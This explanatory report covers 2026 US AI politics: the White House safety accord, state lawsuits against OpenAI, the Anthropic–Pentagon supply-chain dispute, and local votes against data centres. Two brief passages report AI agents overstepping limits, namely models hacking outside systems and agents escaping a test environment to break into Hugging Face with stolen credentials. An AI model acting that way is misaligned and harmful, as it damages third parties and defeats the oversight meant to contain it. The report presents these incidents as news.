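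| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| House draft | Released for comment in June 2026 | Publish a framework covering catastrophic risk, the security of models and their use inside the company | Up to $1 million per day |
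| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, independent audits and board oversight | None |

On paper, the accord calls for independent audits, which California's SB 53 does not require. But the two also differ in what happens if a company breaks its commitments. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Promising better internal controls achieves little if managers can ignore what those controls reveal.

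The signers disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei, whose company had fought the Pentagon in public earlier in the year, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, the White House adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Trump said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

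The accord was at least partly aimed at voters. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17–20 found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence. Asked whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans in November, Trump said the companies would make communities "happy" and contribute a great deal to them. Public worry is a plausible reason why he went from calling the danger a hoax to endorsing outside audits in less than two weeks. But the companies, which were the better-funded side, accepted no legal duty, so the decision did not go against them.

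The event also made a divided industry look united. Trump told reporters that there was "a lot of commonality" among the executives, who included Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, though the two had been funding opposite sides of the political contest. Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Like the crowd in Schattschneider's street fight, the public has less reason to join in if the rivals appear to have settled their differences.

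### State officials and the voters they want

State politicians had more to gain from continuing the fight, though California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had not always wanted it. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill that most of the industry opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, which required less of companies and which Anthropic supported. The public's views had changed much less than the bill in that time. Because the companies were divided, Newsom could regulate the industry with the support of one of its leading members.

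By 2026 Newsom was a likely presidential candidate, and he was appealing to voters far beyond California. On September 18 he signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches" to shut their systems down. He said on his podcast that day that Washington "needs to do its job". Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's governor and another likely candidate, had given a speech on AI risk the day before. Colvin reported that both men admitted that a state can do little about a global technology. They were probably competing with each other as much as with Trump. By December, according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the front-runners for 2028 had "already drawn out clear dividing lines" on AI.

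Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can act against a company without waiting for a legislature. In September, 26 of them, from both parties, asked Congress to regulate AI immediately and to preserve the states' power to oversee it. Their letter cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists their demands, which include federal oversight of safety testing and government-led investigations with public findings.

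Three weeks later, on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and caring, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

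The states sued under consumer protection law, which forbids companies to sell a dangerous product and then lie about it. The cases may therefore depend on whether judges and juries think OpenAI was honest about ChatGPT's safety. New Mexico had used the same approach against Meta. A jury in that case imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later added $567 million. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users, and in August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Platformer expects the company to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

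The suits are mostly about children and consumers, but some of their demands concern frontier AI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. Idaho's lawsuit alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Republican officials were asking judges for a restriction on AI development that no Republican Congress had come close to passing. About two weeks earlier, a Republican president had announced an agreement that relied on the companies' good faith.

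Four of the attorneys general presented the litigation together at the Iowa Capitol, 20 days before the election. Iowa's Brenna Bird quoted Sam Altman's recent remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and replied that "we refuse to accept that". Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had introduced more than 150 bills, most of which had not received even a committee vote. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, also quotes West Virginia's JB McCuskey, who answered the White House's main argument without rejecting it by saying he wanted American AI to be better than China's and safe for children "at the exact same time".

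Bird was seeking re-election, and a public event against a big technology company is useful to a candidate whatever happens in court. *A D.C. PAC Brenna Bird co-leads is planning to launch* (Brennan, 2026) reported in August that the Republican Attorneys General Association would spend $7 million on advertising for Bird and candidates in 12 other states. The association announced that campaign seven weeks before the lawsuits, so it probably did not design the advertising around them. Beyond the speeches and the timing of the suits, there is therefore little evidence that the suits were used for campaigning.

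The industry also has reason to care who holds these offices. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general reviewed its change of corporate structure in 2025. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new group linked to the industry bought a burst of advertising in the state's Democratic primary for attorney general.

Courts give the public leverage over AI companies in a different way from elections. Almost no voter ranks AI above the cost of living, but a juror who distrusts AI companies can act on that distrust without doing so, because a jury decides only the case before it. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska said he wanted "Nebraska parents" on the jury. Judges can still narrow a case or overturn a verdict, and lawyers settle most lawsuits of this kind, but the company has to negotiate with a jury's likely reaction in mind.

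A lawsuit against one company can also divide it from its rivals. In August Meta settled claims from nearly every state over children's use of social media for up to $18 billion, then quickly urged its competitors to adopt the same safety measures. OpenAI now says it wants state policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". A business that bears a cost alone gains when its competitors have to bear it too, so public pressure on one developer may lead it to support rules for all developers.

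### Rival countries

The largest governments present AI differently at home and abroad. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race* and encourages other countries to buy American AI. Days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to share its technology with developing countries. At home it promotes an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through industry and public services. The European Union presents its 2024 AI Act to Europeans as protection for their safety and rights, and to other countries as a model to copy. Since 2025 the European Commission has also promised to make Europe an "AI continent", after complaints that EU rules were holding companies back.

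This competition does not necessarily help the public, because a race gives each government an excuse to reject limits that the other has not accepted. Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety even after progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Smaller countries may gain more from the rivalry, because both sides want their business and their votes at the United Nations. The Straits Times published reports in September that developing countries were asking for a bigger say over AI and that Singapore had proposed a UN convention on AI safety.

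Foreign governments also try to influence what Americans think, sometimes under false names. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. The first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026) reports that Chinese-speaking users in the second group asked for slogans and cartoons against Trump's trade and technology policies.

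Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026) reported that the first campaign posed as Americans on X, but that OpenAI found no evidence it had meaningfully reached people beyond its own network or shifted opinion. That finding is more believable because OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if opposition to them looked foreign. The share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in March to 61% in a survey that ended in mid-July. That 12-point rise represents more than 30 million adults, far too many for a few unnoticed accounts to have persuaded.

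Alethea, a company that studies online threats, looked at a wider range of activity in the first half of 2026 and found pro-Kremlin accounts, Chinese state outlets and Iranian media spreading criticism of American data centres. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) concluded that most of Alethea's examples were translations or reposts of accurate American journalism, such as thermal images aired by the broadcaster PBS. Alethea did not dispute this and told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", but it warned that such activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects if left unchecked.

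Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the October lawsuits in much the same way. Its English report gave the states' allegations and OpenAI's reply, and an American newspaper could have printed it almost unchanged. The report may still serve China's interests by telling foreign readers that American AI is dangerous.

Claims about foreign influence have also become a way to discredit domestic opponents. Trump said China was driving the anger at data centres, and residents disagreed, according to a report in The Star on September 1. In Utah, hundreds of people had protested against the approval of a 40,000-acre data centre. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later admitted he had none, and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

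## What happened when Anthropic and the US government fell out in public?

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon took a contract dispute to the public. More people sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon, and downloads of the company's Claude app rose sharply for a few days. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic from its supply chain anyway, and the expulsion still stood in late November. OpenAI, which had stepped in to replace Anthropic, made the clearest concession to public anger.

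### How a contract dispute became public

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

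Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. It was hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a danger to the military with treating its product as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement two days later.

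The table lists the main events that followed. The appeals court dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the supply-chain label and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI announces its own agreement with the Pentagon |
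| March 4 | Anthropic receives formal notice of the label. Within days the Pentagon sets a limit of 180 days for removing Claude |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington |
| March 26 | Lin suspends the measures challenged in California |
| April 8 | The appeals court refuses to suspend the label challenged in Washington |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
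| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The courts could reach opposite results because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Lin's case concerned one of them, a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" military systems, as well as Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that an official wrote after the announcements.

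The Washington case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling struck down the wider penalties, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. As of November 20, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

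### What each side said, and to whom

Amodei addressed the February 26 statement to the general public. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but argued that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. His two reasons, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), were that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without endangering troops and civilians, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

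A week later, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label did not affect the "vast majority" of them and applied only to work on Pentagon contracts.

Trump and Hegseth spoke mainly to their own supporters. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said it was putting American lives at risk. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and said the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, was more restrained, saying the department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

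OpenAI tried to satisfy both audiences. Sam Altman announced on February 27 that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence that humans be responsible for the use of force. OpenAI then claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails" than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of any of this. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the contract's protections were weaker than OpenAI had implied.

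Amodei was blunter in a memo to staff, which The Information published in early March. He called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" and said that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump and did support AI regulation, a cause to which it had given $20 million in February.

### The argument for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's case is stronger than Hegseth's post made it sound. Americans can vote out a president who misuses the military, but not Amodei. Joel Thayer made this point in a response to Lin's ruling from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but said it should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

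Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave an example of how such a veto might work. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing an attack might not have time for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use, but Michael's worry would apply even if the company had good intentions.

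Opponents of Anthropic also said that it was demanding protection it already had. *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that a promise to obey the law already ruled out mass surveillance, because the government itself said this was illegal. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about someone and then use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of that person's life. Congress is the natural body to close any such gaps, and the two sides mainly disagreed about who should decide what was allowed in the meantime.

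This argument gives the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else. Anthropic never denied that the Pentagon could do so and repeatedly offered to help it switch, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose another supplier. But it is much harder to justify Hegseth's order on the same grounds, because the order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts office.

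The appeals court majority relied on a narrower concern, that Anthropic might design a future version of Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that this is true of every company's models, so the case for singling out Anthropic depended on whether the Pentagon could trust the company. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and described Hegseth's decision as "a spectacular overreach".

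Some military figures also took Anthropic's side. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, had led Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme that Google abandoned in 2018 after its employees protested. He called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said he had more sympathy for the company than he'd had for Google.

### What the polls found

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults on February 25, two days before the government acted on its threats. Each question about the dispute was more specific than the last, and support for Anthropic fell each time, especially among Republicans. The figures below come from ITIF's memo on the results (2026).

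| Statement | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Penalising Anthropic would be government overreach (asked of people who knew of the dispute) | 50% | 57% | 39% |

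Of those who knew about the dispute, 35% thought the penalty was necessary for national security, and Republicans leaned that way by 44% to 39%. Hegseth therefore had little reason to fear his own party's voters.

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth in a poll held from March 8 to 12, after the penalties took effect. In a poll for Demand Progress, an advocacy group, 53% of voters said the government should not be able to force companies to give it unrestricted access to AI for military operations. That rose to 66%, including 52% of Republicans, when the purpose was analysing Americans' personal data.

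A poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation also found overwhelming support for limits on AI surveillance, but it adds little to the other polls because the group shares a leader with the Public First network, which Anthropic helps to fund. All these polls date from the height of the dispute, so they don't show whether people still held the same views in the autumn, when almost no one named AI as the issue that decided their vote.

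### The boycott and the app charts

People angry with OpenAI could act immediately. On Saturday, February 28, the day after OpenAI's announcement, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, to nearly four times the previous day's number, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026), which cited the analytics firm Sensor Tower. That increase doesn't show how many people left. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775% the same day.

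Downloads were less dramatic for ChatGPT than for Claude. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* gives daily changes for the United States. If each is a change from the previous day, Saturday's downloads compare with Thursday's as follows:

- Claude: 1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07, so downloads roughly doubled in two days.
- ChatGPT: 1.14 × 0.87 ≈ 0.99, so Saturday's fall merely cancelled Friday's rise.

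ChatGPT's downloads kept falling on Sunday. But the early figures suggest that Claude gained many new users, most of whom would not otherwise have downloaded ChatGPT.

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday and was still there on Monday. Part of its rise came from Anthropic's earlier Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Claude had ranked 42nd before they aired and had stayed in the top ten since, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. The dispute also gave Anthropic a great deal of free publicity, and some people may have downloaded Claude out of curiosity.

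An online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, according to WrittenlyHub's *1.5 Million Users Are Quitting ChatGPT*. The campaign had an incentive to report a high number, and "action" may mean less than cancelling. Even if all 1.5 million had stopped using ChatGPT, they would have equalled only 0.6% of the 250.5 million people who used its mobile app each day (ContentGrip, *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*).

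Most of these measurements cover a single weekend. In September, according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which suggests that investors did not see a lasting loss of customers large enough to threaten the company.

### Employees and other allies

According to WrittenlyHub, more than 600 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. They were a small share of staff, but both companies compete hard for AI researchers and cannot easily ignore them. In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a legal brief for Anthropic in Washington, and they filed it again in April. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology.

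Much of the business world also sided with Anthropic. Technology trade associations, investors, civil liberties groups and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting it. The trade associations had a direct interest, because their members feared the government could do the same to them. AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. In October, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

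### Did public opinion change anything?

On Monday, March 2, after the weekend of removals and bad reviews, Altman published a memo to staff announcing additional terms for OpenAI's contract. The Pentagon would not "intentionally" use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. The agreement also barred intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using the system. Townhall quoted a Business Insider report that the change followed "public concerns". Altman later called the deal's timing "opportunistic and sloppy".

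The timing makes public pressure a likely cause of the concession, but Altman was also responding to employees, and the two kinds of pressure can't be separated. The concession was modest, since OpenAI kept the contract and the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as accidental. Still, the Pentagon had to accept explicit language on surveillance from OpenAI days after expelling Anthropic, which had insisted on its own.

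Public sympathy did not make the Pentagon withdraw the label, and Anthropic's appeal to the public may have provoked the label in the first place. Trump and Hegseth both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin concluded that they meant public pressure, because the private negotiations had been polite throughout. In a memo, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought it plausible that the government would have made a quiet deal once it had punished the company publicly.

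The same publicity then helped Anthropic in court, because the First Amendment protects speech about public affairs and Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against such speech. That protection would have applied even if the public had sided with Hegseth. But the appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the label, because it did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war.

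The military's need for Claude explains the government's mixed behaviour better than the polls do. Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) cites a source who said the military was using it in operations in Iran. Even in his angry post, Trump allowed six months to phase Claude out. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Lin had by then suspended Trump's order to federal agencies, so the agencies were legally free to do so.

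Business customers pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction from app users. More than a hundred told the company they were afraid of or confused about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic told the court that the full penalties could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Lin's injunction, rather than the surge in downloads, prevented most of that damage. By September, investors were considering a leaked prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

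Congress may yet limit the label's use. By late July, a defence bill included a provision that would forbid officials to apply the label to an American company for refusing contract terms. Public sympathy may have encouraged this, but the trade associations' objections explain it at least as well.

### What consumers could and could not do

Consumers had some influence over OpenAI because it could lose them as customers, but almost none over the Pentagon, which sells them nothing. Like jurors, they could also act on their views about AI without ranking it above the cost of living, since switching to another free app takes a few minutes. In these respects, the market was a better channel for public opinion than the November election.

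Public pressure worked because the companies were divided. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, people who objected to them would have had no prominent rival to move to. The episode therefore gives the leverage hypothesis some support. But the pressure changed only a few lines of OpenAI's contract, and the government, by far the richest party, could still use OpenAI's models and exclude Anthropic's from defence work.

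Consumers could choose only between the positions that companies offered. Someone who downloaded Claude to protest against military AI got a product that the military was reportedly using in a war, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations. On September 29, four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, Anthropic joined OpenAI in signing the White House accord, which set no limits on military use.

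## Where has public opposition changed a decision, and where has it failed?

Residents of some American towns had a more direct choice than app users did. In 2026 they voted on whether to allow data centres nearby, and nearly always voted to restrict or oppose them. Public opposition achieved less when state or federal politicians made the decision. In Texas it changed the governor's policy for two months, and in Congress it had led to almost no AI legislation by the election.

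### What the ballot measures did

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Restrictions or opposition prevailed in 40 of the 41. The table uses the breakdown of results in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks elections.

| What voters did | Measures | Where | Binding? |
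|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Yes |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Yes |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Yes |
| Approved rules on zoning, future votes or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Yes |
| Refused permission for a particular site or deal | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Yes |
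| Opposed data centres in an advisory vote | 9 | Illinois (7), Ohio, New Jersey | No |
| Rejected extra reviews of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Yes |

So 31 of the 40 results bind local officials, while the other nine only tell them what residents want.

Some of the binding votes concerned actual proposals. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused four rezonings that would have let developers build data centres on residential land. In Ashville, 81% rejected the terms on which the village was negotiating with the company EdgeConneX over two data centres, according to *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that other towns acted before anyone had proposed a project, after watching what happened to their neighbours. Janesville, Wisconsin, voted to hold a further vote on any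 development costing more than $450 million on one large site.

Residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Officials elsewhere may take that as a warning, whether or not Meta builds the data centre.

The one exception on November 3 was Harwood, North Dakota, where 325 people voted against the extra reviews and 105 voted for them. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reported that the measure would not have affected the data centre the town had already approved, and that the mayor denied the vote was a simple referendum on data centres.

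Opponents suffered a clearer defeat on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre project, as Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. But the vote was about financing, and builders had started work months earlier. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 results against data centres and one in favour up to mid-November. With Clarksville's two measures included, 46 of 49 results went against data centres.

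These towns are not a random sample, because most of them voted after residents had objected strongly enough to collect signatures. In September, 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled or decided had come from citizens' petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). Even so, the towns don't seem to have been very unusual. Across the measures, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), close to the 76% in NBC's national exit poll, cited by Stanciuc, who said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

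### Were these votes about AI?

The reasons voters gave were mostly local. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time". In Texas, an organiser told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who said there was no money for schools while "giving billions to data centers".

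The measures were also local in content, and none of those that Bonatesta lists regulates AI models. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker from the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies, reports that many of the bans apply to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, a threshold aimed at the largest data centres. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, a rule that could also apply to a factory.

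AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) nevertheless read the results as a sign of cross-party anger over the AI boom. The boom is why companies want so many data centres, so people who resent the buildings are reacting to something AI companies did. But a council could meet most of the complaints with lower bills and quieter cooling, without any company changing how it tests its models. A split-sample survey could separate distrust of AI from objections to the building itself by comparing opposition to a data centre with opposition to a factory of the same size, noise and electricity use. If more people opposed the data centre, distrust of AI would be a likely reason.

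A ban also treats every AI company alike. One of the Texas sites Stanciuc lists, at 6,400 megawatts, is meant mostly to serve Anthropic, which funds campaigns for stricter AI rules. Voters who block such a site slow a company that may agree with them about regulation.

### How much building did opponents stop?

Community opposition stopped 16 American data centres between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports these figures from Relae, which estimates that the projects were worth $64 billion. Local governments formally refused seven of the projects and blocked four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

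An audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis makes local bans look much weaker. In October it examined more than 300 local moratoriums, excluding the state-wide pause in Texas, and found that they were likely to delay only three projects. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, a report by Tom's Hardware, says those projects account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, or 11%. The industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Most moratoriums either did not cover a planned project's site, did not block a permit it needed, or did not overlap with its timeline. A pause on new permits, for instance, does not stop a developer who already has one.

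The two findings are compatible, because only four of Relae's 16 cancellations came from zoning bans. Refusing an application stops a specific building, while a general ban often covers land that nobody was about to build on. The votes in Wilmington and Ashville may have stopped more construction than many of the bans. But a ban can also discourage developers from applying, which neither count would include.

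The $64 billion probably overstates the industry's loss, because developers propose far more than they build. In September, Texas's grid operator was already considering requests for 474 gigawatts, and only three countries have that much generating capacity, according to Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*.

Developers can also sue. Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to pass a data center moratorium, replaced it in June with a checklist of requirements after a lawsuit (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

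Or they can go elsewhere. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said after the election that investment would move to communities "that have not shut themselves off". Kump describes where some of it is already going:

- Federal land. In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission voted 6–1 in May against moving a data centre forward on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved the project on public land nearby, and the developer withdrew its application to the city. Voters' refusal in November to allow data centres on another piece of city land could not affect that decision.
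- States that override their towns. A 2025 law in West Virginia exempts certified data centres from county and municipal rules on construction, zoning and noise.
- Poor areas that want the money. Meta has committed more than $50 billion to a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty.

A developer can avoid a town more easily than a state. Cleanview, a market intelligence firm, estimates that about 40% of pending American capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that 45% of planned capacity is in states likely to restrict it, according to Stanciuc. If all those states acted, developers would have far fewer places to build, and moving would delay them even where they could find land and power.

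But no state has yet let its voters decide directly. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts but failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1. Montminy reports that they are now aiming for November 2027. Until then, opponents who want more than a local ban have to persuade politicians.

### Ohio and Texas

Ohio's Senate race shows that opposition to data centres can move candidates. A year earlier, the candidates had paid the subject little attention (Gearino, 2026, *‘Pitchfork Populism’ Over Data Centers Rattles Ohio’s U.S. Senate Race*). Then OpenAI joined a project on federal land in Pike County that would draw 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large power plants. In July Sherrod Brown released two advertisements aimed at opponents of data centres (Parks, 2026, *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters*).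 By mid-August both Brown and the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, had adjusted their positions (Donaldson, 2026, *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers*).

The two candidates in Ohio's Senate race ended up with quite similar positions on data centres. The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026) reported that both wanted technology companies to pay for the power they used. They disagreed about who was responsible for existing projects and whether Ohio should keep paying to attract more. Neither called for a moratorium like the one New York's governor had announced earlier in the year, although a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

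Husted's bill was milder still, since it would have required state regulators only to consider making the largest users cover their costs. Brown won, but the towns that passed bans restricted building in Ohio more than the Senate campaign did.

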